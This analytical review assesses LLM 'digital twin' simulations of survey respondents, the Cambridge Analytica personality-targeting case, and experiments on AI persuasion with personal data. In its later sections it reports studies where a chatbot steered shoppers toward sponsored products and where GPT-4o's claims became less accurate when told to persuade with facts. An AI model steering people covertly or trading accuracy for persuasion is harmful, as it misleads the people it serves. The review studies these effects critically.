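The accuracy of 0.748 is not significantly better than the 0.746 from demographic facts. The correlation did improve, but 0.197 puts only about 56 of 100 random pairs of people in the right order, compared with 55 for demographic facts. (A model that knew nothing about the person still reached 0.080 because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

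Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the survey data. The highest correlation in these tests was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation switched off. The low figure is therefore not just due to one weak model, although the researchers did not test Claude Opus 5.5.

### Accuracy against correlation

The 500 answers raise the correlation but not the accuracy because accuracy mostly depends on getting the typical answer right. Likewise, in the Likes example, the rule that flagged none of the 10,000 men was still 95.7% accurate.

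The same happens on a scale. Suppose that answers follow a bell curve and that giving everyone the average answer produces an average error of e₀. If a model's predictions correlate with the answers at r, and the model scales them as well as possible, its average error is

e₀ × √(1 − r²)

With an e₀ of 0.25, predicting the average answer for everyone gives an accuracy of 0.75. A correlation of 0.20 raises accuracy only to 0.755. Even a correlation of 0.50, higher than for most predictions from Likes or posts, would raise it only to 0.78. A company that advertises an accuracy of 75% may therefore be selling simulations that capture very little of how its customers differ from one another.

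The results also depend on the kind of correlation used. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each participant, whereas Peng's team calculated them across participants for each question. The two can differ greatly because some answers are typical of almost everyone. For example, nearly everyone agrees more with "I am kind to people" than with "I start quarrels". A model that gave every participant the same typical answers would therefore correlate strongly with most participants across questions, but its answers would not show who is kinder than whom.

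This explains an otherwise surprising result for the Big Five. Park's simulations given only demographic facts correlated with the participants' answers at 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the average spouse's judgments in the meta-analysis of human judges. Nobody can infer a person's extraversion that well from age, race and party. Adding both interviews and survey answers raised the correlation to 0.86. When participants answered again two weeks later, their new answers correlated with their original ones at 0.95.

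### Questions close to what the model already knows

Differences in measurement don't account for the whole gap between the studies. In the latest version, Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.64 for GSS questions with ordered answers, using interviews and surveys together. This is a polychoric correlation, which estimates how strongly the opinions behind the answer categories are related. It tends to be somewhat higher than an ordinary correlation, but if they calculated it question by question, as is usual, 0.64 is still far above 0.20.

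A likely reason is how closely the data related to the questions. The combined simulations had each person's answers to other questions in the same survey, and the interviews covered many of the same broad subjects. A model given a man's church attendance and his opinion of the courts can make a good guess at his view of school prayer. The same information is much less helpful for predicting whether he would accept a job from a firm that hires by algorithm.

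Park and colleagues withheld the answers the model had to predict and removed GSS questions that substantially overlapped with other questions or with the interview, so the simulations did more than look up answers. But attitudes on related subjects are correlated, so these results are a poor guide to how well an interview predicts opinions on subjects far from those it covered.

The 19 new studies support this explanation. The correlation for how strongly people felt a lack of control was 0.555 with all 500 answers and 0.105 with demographic facts. The 500 answers include questionnaires on anxiety and depression, which are closely related to that feeling. Correlations were higher for outcomes related to personality than for political ones.

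Simulations can also seem more accurate than they are on well-known experiments, because the results are in the model's training text. The simulated individuals strongly showed the default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The simulations in the 2025 test on 16 classic experiments could have had the same advantage, but they reproduced only about half of the effects found in the human participants.

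### The structure of a population

Language models have been more successful at reproducing how traits correlate. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, used data from 816 Chinese participants who had responded to 20 Big Five statements and completed nine other questionnaires on subjects such as stress, resilience and self-compassion. They gave several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one person's 20 responses at a time and had them fill in the nine questionnaires as that person.

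Liu and colleagues then calculated the correlations between the scales separately for the simulated and real answers. They reported at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that the two sets of correlations matched with an R² above 0.88. Traits that were closely related among the participants were also closely related in the simulations.

For Gemini, R² was 0.92 but the slope was 1.42, so a correlation of 0.30 among real people became roughly 0.43 among simulated ones. Every language model tested exaggerated correlations in this way.

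Liu and colleagues conclude that models can "precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits from minimal data". The match between the patterns can't support this. If someone randomly shuffled the simulated answers among participants, keeping each set of nine questionnaires intact, every correlation between the nine scales would stay the same, but the answers would have nothing to do with the people they were supposed to represent.

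How well anyone can predict resilience from the Big Five depends on how closely the two are related, so a low correlation might not be due to the model. For this reason, the researchers did not judge the models mainly by individual accuracy. This is fair for comparing models, but a low correlation makes predictions about a particular person's resilience unreliable, whatever its cause.

The exaggeration may have two causes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models filter out the random error that weakens correlations between people's real answers. This would be enough to produce a slope of 1.42 if the scales had an average reliability of about 0.70. A model with only 20 answers also leaves out everything about a person that those answers don't cover. Suppose that neuroticism correlates with stress at 0.50. A model that predicts stress from neuroticism alone would predict low stress for a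 calm man even if his parent were dying. Its predictions would correlate perfectly with neuroticism, but only at 0.50 with people's real stress.

The models that exaggerated most also predicted individuals best. This fits both explanations, but it does show that the models did more than copy the general pattern. Researchers still have to measure how useful the predictions are for each person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) recommends that researchers always state the level at which they test simulations, because a simulation can pass at one level and fail at another.

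### Too little variety

Simulated people tend to resemble one another more than real people do. In the 19 new studies, simulated answers varied less than the participants' answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, a simulation given all 500 of a person's answers was closer to the same model given no personal data (a distance of 0.175) than to that person (0.252). It was closer still to a simulation given only demographic facts (0.132).

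In some experiments, the simulations' answers barely varied. About 45% of the participants in Toubia and colleagues' survey refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a risk of death, even though the disease was twice as deadly. Only 4% of their simulations refused it. When asked to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of the simulations gave the correct answer, 54, because a model that can produce the right answer has trouble imitating someone who doesn't know it.

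*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which argues in favour of such simulations, treats matching human variety as a central requirement. For predicting individuals, though, low variety isn't always a fault. Someone who knows little about a person should guess close to the average, as a regression does. If the simulations varied as much as real people, their average error in the earlier bell-curve example would be

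e₀ × √(2 − 2r)

With an r of 0.20 and an e₀ of 0.25, the error is 0.316, so accuracy falls to 0.68, below the 0.75 from giving everyone the average answer. Simulations with realistic variety are more accurate than the average answer only if r is above 0.50. A developer with weak personal data therefore has to choose between a realistic population and the best guess about each member. *Mind the Gaps* also notes that matching the distribution more closely can make individual answers less accurate.

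More personal data eases this conflict by raising r. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including reduced variety, exaggerated correlations and inflated experimental effects. Basing the simulations on both interviews and survey answers, instead of demographic facts alone, cut most of these distortions by about half. It didn't reduce the simulations' tendency to play the economic games more rationally than people do.

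### Who gets the worst copy

Peng and colleagues found that simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The political difference is probably due in part to the low variety of simulated answers, since a model that stays close to a typical answer is least accurate for people with strong views.

Personal data reduce these differences but do not remove them. In the 2024 version of the interview study, the gap in GSS accuracy between political groups was 12.4 percentage points when the model was given demographic facts and 7.9 when it was given interviews. The gap between racial groups fell from 3.3 to 2.1 points.

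Models can also be wrong about everyone in the same direction. The simulated answers in the 19 new studies showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the real participants' answers did, and less concern that targeted online advertising was intrusive. A company that asked simulated customers whether they minded being profiled would get too favourable an answer.

### Simulated customers

Businesses have adopted the method despite these results. Peng and colleagues report that Simile, a startup based on Park's work, has raised $100 million and that some companies selling simulated respondents are valued at around $1 billion. Toubia and colleagues list ten providers, including the established market research firm Ipsos. There are also non-profit tools. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a platform that uses the 2,058 people from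 Twin-2K-500 by default and can also load other datasets, such as a company's own customer records.

Most customers of these firms want to know the average view of people in a market rather than the view of one person, but the simulations are of limited use for this too. In the 19 studies, the average simulated answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking ten real people. Adding more simulated people wouldn't help much, because they share the model's bias.

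A company can correct this bias by also surveying some real people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) discusses methods that combine simulated and real answers. At best, these methods reduce the number of people needed to 1 − r² of the original number, where r is the correlation between the simulated and real answers. With the correlation of 0.197 from the 19 studies, a survey of 1,000 people would still need about 960. With 0.60, it would need 640. Simulations could therefore save money on subjects close to the data they contain, but the company has to measure the correlation first.

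Joon Sung Park's team write in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, that current systems "must cover some distance before their use is reliable". Park, the lead researcher, told Stanford HAI that an interview-based simulation is like a good friend or a therapist predicting how someone would answer. The comparison fits the survey questions better than the games, where the simulations did no better than a stranger who knew only a few demographic facts.

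Interviews are expensive, so companies are more likely to use the data they already have. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) proposes building simulated individuals from market research firms' repeated surveys and says that customer databases and loyalty programmes could supply similar material. Its standard is only that a simulation behave as a similar person might and that the overall figures match those of the real people. A simulation could meet this standard and still be wrong about the particular customer it represents, which matters if a company uses it to try out a message meant for that customer.

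Consent would also be different for simulations built from digital footprints. Park's participants knew that researchers would simulate them, were paid for their time, and have 25 years to withdraw their data. Stanford restricts access to the individual simulations. A shopper who signs up for a loyalty card agrees to have her purchases recorded, but may never learn that a company has used the record to simulate her answers to questions.

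## Cambridge Analytica and advertising matched to personality

A company that has guessed someone's personality can choose the advertisement most likely to appeal to that kind of person. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became notorious in 2018 for trying to do this with American voters. It held personality scores for about 30 million of them, predicted from Facebook data that most had never knowingly shared. Investigators have documented how the firm got the data, but nobody has shown that the scores changed any votes. The best-known evidence that such matching works comes from advertisements for beauty products and phone games.

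### A paid survey and its takers' friends

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand of the SCL group of companies. In early 2014, SCL's representative Chris Wylie approached Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. Kogan told British MPs in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018) that Wylie first wanted the myPersonality data. David Stillwell declined because he had collected them for academic purposes. Stillwell, Michal Kosinski and Kogan offered to predict personality scores for SCL instead. SCL thought the $500,000 that Stillwell and Kosinski requested was too much, and Kogan took on the work without them. Stanford Graduate School of Business says that Kosinski never worked for Cambridge Analytica.

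Kogan's company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract with SCL in June 2014. SCL paid about $800,000 for a survey firm to recruit between 200,000 and 300,000 people. Participants earned three or four dollars each for answering a questionnaire and logging in to Facebook through GSR's app. The app collected their names, birth dates, locations, genders and Likes, and the same details about any friends whose privacy settings allowed it. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, or roughly 290 for each person who used it.

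GSR used the usual method of training a model on participants' Likes and questionnaire answers, then applied the model to their friends, who had not answered the questionnaire. SCL and GSR matched the predicted scores to SCL's existing records by name, date of birth and location. A voter's file could then contain their address, how often they voted, their likely party and their predicted personality.

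Many accounts describe the app as a personality quiz called thisisyourdigitallife. Kogan says that it became a quiz only after he had collected the data for SCL, and that the quiz version had a few hundred users and supplied no data to the firm.

### What investigators found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. It gave its final account in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

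SCL claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. The most detailed dataset the ICO listed had 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, and the personality data amounted to ten data points on each of 30 million. SCL's analysts mostly used free, widely available software, and the ICO saw no sign of proprietary methods. Their models had some success with people in the training data but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the firm was telling the public.

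SCL used its scores to find groups of similar voters for political advertising. The ICO suspected that some of the GSR data were used in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine whether any specific campaign activity had used them. Kogan (2018) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* that he had seen no evidence that the Trump campaign used the data to target voters.

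The ICO found that SCL had no involvement in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about UKIP party membership data. The voter data that GSR sold to SCL covered Americans. Some later research still lists the Vote Leave campaign among the firm's clients, including *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* in its introduction. Byline Times (2020) warned that some Brexit supporters had made the opposite mistake by presenting the ICO's letter, which was limited in scope, as proof that nobody had done anything wrong.

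### How wrong were the scores?

Kogan told MPs that calling the data accurate was "scientifically ridiculous", according to the Guernsey Press article *Facebook data in Cambridge Analytica row ‘highly inaccurate’, says academic* (2018). In his written evidence, he estimated that the scores were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%.

He didn't define "right", but the two figures are consistent with each other. If the traits were independent and equally hard to predict, a model that was right about 40% of the time on each would be right on all five for 1% of people (0.4⁵) and wrong on all five for 8% (0.6⁵). If "right" meant placing someone in the correct third (low, middle or high), guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the model would be only a little better than guessing.

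Kogan also said that the scores were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming that everyone is average. This comparison understates their usefulness. As with the simulated individuals, scores can have a larger average error than guessing the average for everyone and still help to rank people, which is all an advertiser needs to find the most extraverted tenth of a list.

By 2018, Kogan had good reason to play down what he had sold, but the ICO's finding on accuracy supports him. He also argued, more practically, that a campaign had little need for the scores because Facebook's own tools offered a better way to reach people with a particular personality.

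### Three field experiments

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell, used those tools. Facebook let advertisers choose people by their Likes but not by their personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to pick the ten Likes whose fans had the highest average extraversion and the ten whose fans had the lowest. They treated users associated with "Making People Laugh" as extraverted and those associated with "Stargate" as introverted. They did the same for openness.

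In the first experiment, the researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to women. They made some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and aimed each kind at both groups. The second experiment used the same design for a crossword app, with advertisements matched to openness. In the third, they promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were more introverted than average. They compared the company's usual advertisement, which promised intense action, with one that offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The campaigns reached about 3.7 million people in total, according to the published counts.

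The reported gains of up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases are in the data, but the underlying rates are low. The table gives purchases or app installs per 100,000 people reached.

| Audience | Product | Matched advertisement | Other advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | Beauty products | 16 | 8 |
| Extraverted women | Beauty products | 14 | 11 |
| Low openness | Crossword app | 956 | 415 |
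| High openness | Crossword app | 478 | 537 |
| Introverted players | Puzzle game | 374 | 324 |

Across both beauty audiences, matched advertisements led to 15 purchases per 100,000 women and mismatched ones to 10, so the 50% gain amounts to one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women reached. Both kinds of advertisement had a click rate of 0.33%. The 40% gain in clicks comes from the crossword app, where about 15 in 1,000 people clicked on a matched advertisement and 11 in 1,000 on a mismatched one.

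Small differences like these can still be profitable. The retailer spent about £8 on advertising for each purchase from a matched advertisement and about £13 for each from a mismatched one. Kosinski told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the research had confirmed that psychological targeting is an effective tool of mass persuasion.

But without matching, a company would realistically show everyone whichever single advertisement works best, not deliberately show people the wrong one. In the beauty campaign, the advertisement designed for introverts would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 if equal numbers of both audiences had seen it, compared with 15.1 for matching. The gain from matching is therefore 11%, rather than the 54% found by comparing it with mismatched advertisements. Even the 11% depends on the difference among extraverted women, which is small enough that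 it could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the advertisement designed for people low in openness had the higher install rate in both audiences, so matching had no advantage over showing it to everyone.

### Did Facebook choose the buyers?

In a letter to the journal that published the study, three marketing researchers objected that the campaigns were not randomised experiments. An advertiser specifies an audience, but Facebook's system selects which members see each advertisement, favouring those predicted to respond. Some users may also have seen both versions.

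Suppose, for example, that 5 in 100,000 casual shoppers and 50 in 100,000 keen shoppers will buy a product, whatever the advertisement says. If 30% of the people who see advertisement A are keen shoppers, but only 10% of those who see B, and the rest are casual shoppers, then there will be 18.5 purchases per 100,000 people who see A and 9.5 per 100,000 who see B. A looks almost twice as persuasive, although the wording had no effect.

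Optimisation could fully explain the beauty results only if the system had found better customers for one advertisement among introverts and for the other among extraverts. Matz and colleagues replied that optimisation was extremely unlikely to produce such a pattern consistently across several studies with different methods. The equal click rates in the beauty campaign give their reply some support, because sending one advertisement to people who were more likely to click should have raised its click rate. The system could still have found people who were more likely to buy after clicking.

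The crossword figures are harder to defend because the largest effect in the table, among people low in openness, comes from the most uneven comparison. In that group, the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926, and the costs per install imply spending of about $240 and $100. The published figures don't show whether the researchers or Facebook caused this imbalance.

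Another group of critics argued that matching had raised clicks in only two of five comparisons, and that those two advertisements were probably just better made. This is a serious possibility for the puzzle game, because the researchers did not show the calmer advertisement to a comparison group of extraverts. They do, however, point to further analyses against this explanation. A difference in quality can't explain the beauty campaign's results, because each kind of advertisement sold more to the audience it was designed for.

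Matz and colleagues suggested that others repeat the work with Facebook's newer tools for A/B tests, which compare two versions of an advertisement. These tools haven't settled whether the wording itself persuades people, because the platform can still deliver the two versions to different kinds of people. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) presents simulations and a real campaign in which this happened, and BBC Science Focus' *Facebook is still experimenting on you in really strange ways, research claims* reports the same problem at Google. Such tests remain useful for predicting which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings. A retailer could therefore sensibly act on the 2017 results without knowing whether the wording had persuaded anyone.

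### Where matching loses its force

Suppose that a matched advertisement sells D more items per 100,000 people than a mismatched one, provided the advertiser has judged their personality correctly. For people whom the advertiser has misjudged, the "matched" advertisement is really the wrong one, and it sells D fewer. If the advertiser is right about a share q of the audience, the difference across the whole audience is

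q × D − (1 − q) × D = (2q − 1) × D

Audiences selected by Likes are very mixed in personality. The researchers describe the puzzle game's audience as highly introverted, with an average extraversion of −0.25. If that figure is in standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve of normal width, about 60% of these players were more introverted than average and 40% were more extraverted. With a q of 0.6, the measured difference is only a fifth of D, so a true difference of 10 sales per 100,000 would appear as 2.

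The trait must also affect what people want from the product. If half of the audience cares only about the price of a lipstick, the difference falls from 2 to 1. An advertisement that conveys the trait half as well as intended would halve it again. Better data could reduce the loss from imperfect prediction, but it would not make people who care only about price respond to a sociable slogan.

The researchers call their results a conservative estimate because they relied on a single Like per person instead of a full profile. But by the same formula, if 65% of the women in each beauty audience really had the assigned personality, correctly matched women would have had to make about 21 purchases per 100,000, and mismatched women fewer than 4, to produce the observed rates of 15 and 10. A sixfold difference is large for a change of wording and pictures, so chance, Facebook's delivery or other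 differences between the fans of "Stargate" and "Making People Laugh" may have contributed.

Using Likes to target voters by personality has further weaknesses. The political scientist Eitan Hersh, who testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, doubted in *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2018) that Likes correlate highly with personality. He also saw a limitation in using personality traits to target voters. A campaign with a voter file also has records that are more directly related to turnout and party than a personality score is.

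### Later tests of matched messages

Newer studies avoid Facebook's delivery system by having participants judge advertisements directly. Earlier work had found that people judge political advertisements more persuasive when these suit their level of openness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) compared matched and mismatched advertisements and found that this advantage persisted even when people knew they were being targeted. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) found similar matching effects for openness and extraversion in ratings of iPhone advertisements written by a language model.

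These results make it more plausible that matching has some effect. But the 2025 study measured openness with a questionnaire, which avoids much of the error a campaign would face in inferring it from Likes. People can also find an advertisement persuasive without changing their vote, and the 2017 experiments measured only clicks, purchases and installs.

The evidence for ordinary targeting is stronger. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. When the extension replaced targeted advertisements with untargeted ones for some of these users, their clicks fell sharply. Facebook's targeting mainly decides which product to show to whom, whereas personality matching changes how an advertisement presents a given product. Someone who has just looked at tents is a good prospect for a tent whether she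 is shy or outgoing. This fits Kogan's view that Facebook's tools were more useful to SCL than his scores.

### The misuse of the data

The data collection breached people's privacy whether or not the advertising worked. GSR disclosed in its terms that it could sell survey-takers' data, but Facebook presented those terms only as a link, and the survey-takers' friends never saw them. Friends could prevent the collection only by restricting a privacy setting beforehand. In May 2014, Kogan asked Facebook for extended access to user data, and Facebook refused because the request would breach its terms. But it left the app running for a grace period, during which GSR collected data for commercial purposes.

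The data then spread beyond SCL. Kogan says that Wylie's company, Eunoia, received all the page Likes of users in the United States, whereas SCL received only about 4% of the Likes. The ICO found evidence that data had been shared with the universities of Cambridge and Toronto, and it found data stored with little thought for security in personal Gmail accounts and other places. In April 2017, SCL's director, Alexander Nix, certified to Facebook that the firm had permanently deleted everything. SCL employees did delete data around that time, but the ICO found evidence of confusion among them about how well the deletion had worked.

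A file that wrongly labels a voter as neurotic still contains her name, address and voting record, and she can't correct a score she doesn't know exists.

SCL Elections was fined £18,000 after the ICO prosecuted it for ignoring an enforcement notice. Nix is banned from serving as a company director for seven years. Facebook paid a penalty of £500,000. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data about at least a million people in the UK, so the penalty came to no more than 50p per person.

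## What personal data add to a persuasive language model

In the 2017 field experiments, people had to write each version of an advertisement, so the researchers could match messages only to a few broad types of customer. A language model can write a new version for every recipient at almost no cost. But its message may work just because the model argues well, so the value of the personal data is how much more persuasive the same model is when it knows something about the recipient.

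### Three messages instead of two

To measure what personal data add to a model's persuasiveness, researchers should randomly assign people to a message tailored to them, a generic message from the same model, or a message tailored to someone else. Suppose these shift opinions by 9, 8 and 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The personal data add 1 point, the difference between the tailored and the generic message. Without the generic message, researchers would measure a gain of 2 points, because they would be combining the benefit of a good match with the harm from a bad one.

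A model told to tailor its text may write something longer or livelier that would appeal to anyone. Researchers can test for this by showing some readers a message tailored to someone else. If it persuades them as well as a message tailored to them, the fit between message and reader isn't what makes the text persuasive.

### From matched advertisements to political conversations

Most of the experiments in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) had no generic message for comparison, but the last one did. In it, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers. The researchers already had Big Five scores for the 297 participants and told ChatGPT each person's most extreme trait. People rated the first Rome advertisement they saw 7 points higher if it was tailored than if it was generic, on a scale converted to 0 to 100 (95% interval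 about 2 to 12). Those who saw the tailored version first also said they would spend $117 more on the trip (about $5 to $228). The differences for the trainers were smaller and could be due to chance.

Nobody received an advertisement tailored to someone else, so the Rome result may partly reflect how the advertisements were written rather than the tailoring. In the published examples, the generic advertisement is shorter than all three tailored ones and ends in a string of hashtags. Participants also said only what they would spend.

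Tailoring helped less with political messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment with 8,587 people on four political issues. GPT-4 wrote tailored messages using demographic and political facts that the recipients had supplied. Its messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the generic ones. In a University of Oxford news release (2024), the researchers point out that even leading models could not always reproduce the range of opinions within narrow demographic groups. Knowing a recipient's age, sex and party is of little help in tailoring a message if the model misjudges what people in that group think.

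Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed with their critics that this result doesn't rule out effective personalization by AI. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt and thought the true potential might be higher. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, again found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones had a clear advantage over a generic message.

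In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) obtained a more favourable result from debates. They had 900 people in the United States each debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes on subjects such as school uniforms. Some opponents received data on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table shows how much the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent afterwards differed from those in debates between two people without such data.

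| Opponent | Change in the odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The 81% compares a model that has personal data with a person who doesn't, so it also includes any advantage GPT-4 has over human debaters. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 isolates the effect of the data, which raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The reported P value of 0.04 implies an interval of roughly 2% to 117%, so the gain could be negligible or very large. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with data shifted opinions by 9 points (interval 3 to 15) more than a human opponent did, on a scale converted to 0 to 100. This figure also includes any advantage GPT-4 has over human debaters.

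The gain was much smaller in the largest test. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They personalized these conversations in three ways. The first added the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it to the model's prompt. The second trained models on past conversations together with this information and nine demographic and political facts. The third used a separate model with all of these data to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

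Hackenburg and colleagues report that personalization added an average of 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of 5%. None of the three personalization methods added more than 1 point in any experiment. Other changes had much larger effects.

| Change | Points added | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
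| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 | – |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) | – |

The results in the last two rows are also unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). But the instruction to use facts lowered the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

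The political results from 2024 and 2025 are compatible. If precision depended only on the number of participants, an experiment with 8,587 people would have an interval about three times as wide, or roughly 0.6 points either way, so it could easily miss a gain of 0.43 points.

### Donations, advice and purchases in 2026

Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalization, and most tested simple one-off situations such as rating a single message. Newer experiments have added real money, larger profiles and repeated contact.

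In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared all three kinds of message. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six short appeals for cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the appeals and people wrote the rest. Each tailored appeal addressed one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. The wrongly tailored appeals addressed the group opposite to the reader's, so an older, religious, right-leaning man saw an appeal aimed at a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

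In the first experiment, tailored appeals did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. In the second, the average tailored appeal received 13.7% of the bonus, the average generic appeal 11.1%, and the average wrongly tailored appeal 11.0%. On average, a tailored appeal raised about a quarter of a cent more than a generic one. Among donors, tailored appeals' share of the donations was 7.2 percentage points larger than that of generic appeals (2.3 to 12.2).

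These donation figures combine appeals written by GPT-4.5 with appeals written by people. In the second experiment, the human writers wrote their tailored appeals for readers like themselves. Caffier and colleagues report persuasiveness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, separately for GPT-4.5 and the human writers.

| Writer, second experiment | Generic | Tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
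| GPT-4.5 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| People | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |

For GPT-4.5, a correct profile did not improve the ratings, and a wrong one lowered them. By this measure, a charity that had to guess its readers' profiles would do better to send everyone the generic appeal. But the wrong profiles in this experiment were about as wrong as they could be. A guess that is wrong only about someone's age should do less harm. In the second experiment, even the opposite profile hardly reduced donations.

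In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave the model much more information about users. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had a profile of the user based on a questionnaire that typically took 26 minutes. For another, it received summaries of the previous days' conversations. For the control group, it had no information about the user.

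After the first conversation, both groups with personalized chatbots reported less willingness to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group. Their ratings were lower by 0.39 points for the chatbot with a questionnaire profile (0.15 to 0.63) and by 0.34 points for the chatbot with a memory (0.12 to 0.56). The chatbot with a memory had no stored information yet and differed from the control only in its instructions on how to personalize. Clumsy use of personal information, or even just the instruction to use it, can therefore put people off. The gap for the questionnaire group shrank by about 0.05 points a day, which would leave half of it on the fifth day.

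At the end, the memory group accepted about half a suggestion more than the control group in a task about unusual uses for a household object (0.48, interval 0.06 to 0.90). This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so it may be a chance finding. The memory group did not accept more impossible suggestions. People in all three groups disclosed more about themselves over time. Disclosure rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the groups did not differ in how much they said they had disclosed. The chatbot's task was to give advice rather than to change anyone's mind, so a company using the same data to sell something might get different results.

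A change in opinion doesn't always lead to a change in behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment with 407 people in a fictional scenario. The cues that changed how much an assistant persuaded them had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

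A model can also change behaviour a great deal without a profile of the person. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot only listed such products first, and 61.2% did when it actively promoted them. The difference of 34.4 percentage points (about 28 to 41) came from the chatbot's instructions, not from extra information about the shoppers. A choice between similar products is probably easier to influence than a political opinion.

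### What a model can find out by asking

Whether personal data help depends partly on how much a model can say. Suppose there are four arguments for a policy, and each one shifts a different quarter of people by 8 points and everyone else by 2. If the message has room for only one argument and the model picks at random, the average shift is 3.5 points. If a profile identifies the right argument for each person, the average is 8. In a longer conversation, the model can ask what worries the person or try all four arguments, and so reach 8 points without a profile.

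Personal data may have helped more in the debates than in the British conversations because GPT-4 had room for fewer arguments in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered. They found no difference in style between debates with and without personal data, and they suspect that the data affected which issues GPT-4 raised. The British conversations averaged seven turns, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts. With so many claims, it was more likely to include the one that mattered to the person, even without personal data.

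The length of the exchange can't fully explain the result, because tailoring the single political messages of 2024 didn't help either. The problem there was probably the data, because a person's age and party are a poor guide to which argument will change her mind. Even perfect data would help only if different arguments work best on different people.

The British study used more relevant data, namely a person's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it. But people readily share both in a conversation about the issue, so the gain of 0.43 points partly measures the benefit of knowing them a few minutes earlier. It is weaker evidence about the benefit of knowing facts that people would not volunteer, such as debts or an illness.

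### Would years of records do more?

Salvi's team and the researchers who tested the Rome advertisements both expect richer data to make tailoring more effective. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion*, Teeny, one of the Rome researchers, describes chat histories as a window into people's private thoughts and feelings. The article suggests that demographic facts may be too broad, whereas behavioural data record what someone clicks on or writes.

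In theory, extra data can't make a model less persuasive, because it could ignore them and send its best generic message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, therefore says it is more useful to ask which kinds of personalization help, and by how much, than whether personalization can work at all. In practice, models may use the data badly. When researchers gave ChatGPT a full personality profile for the Rome advertisements, it wrote one sentence for each trait in turn, so they used a single trait instead.

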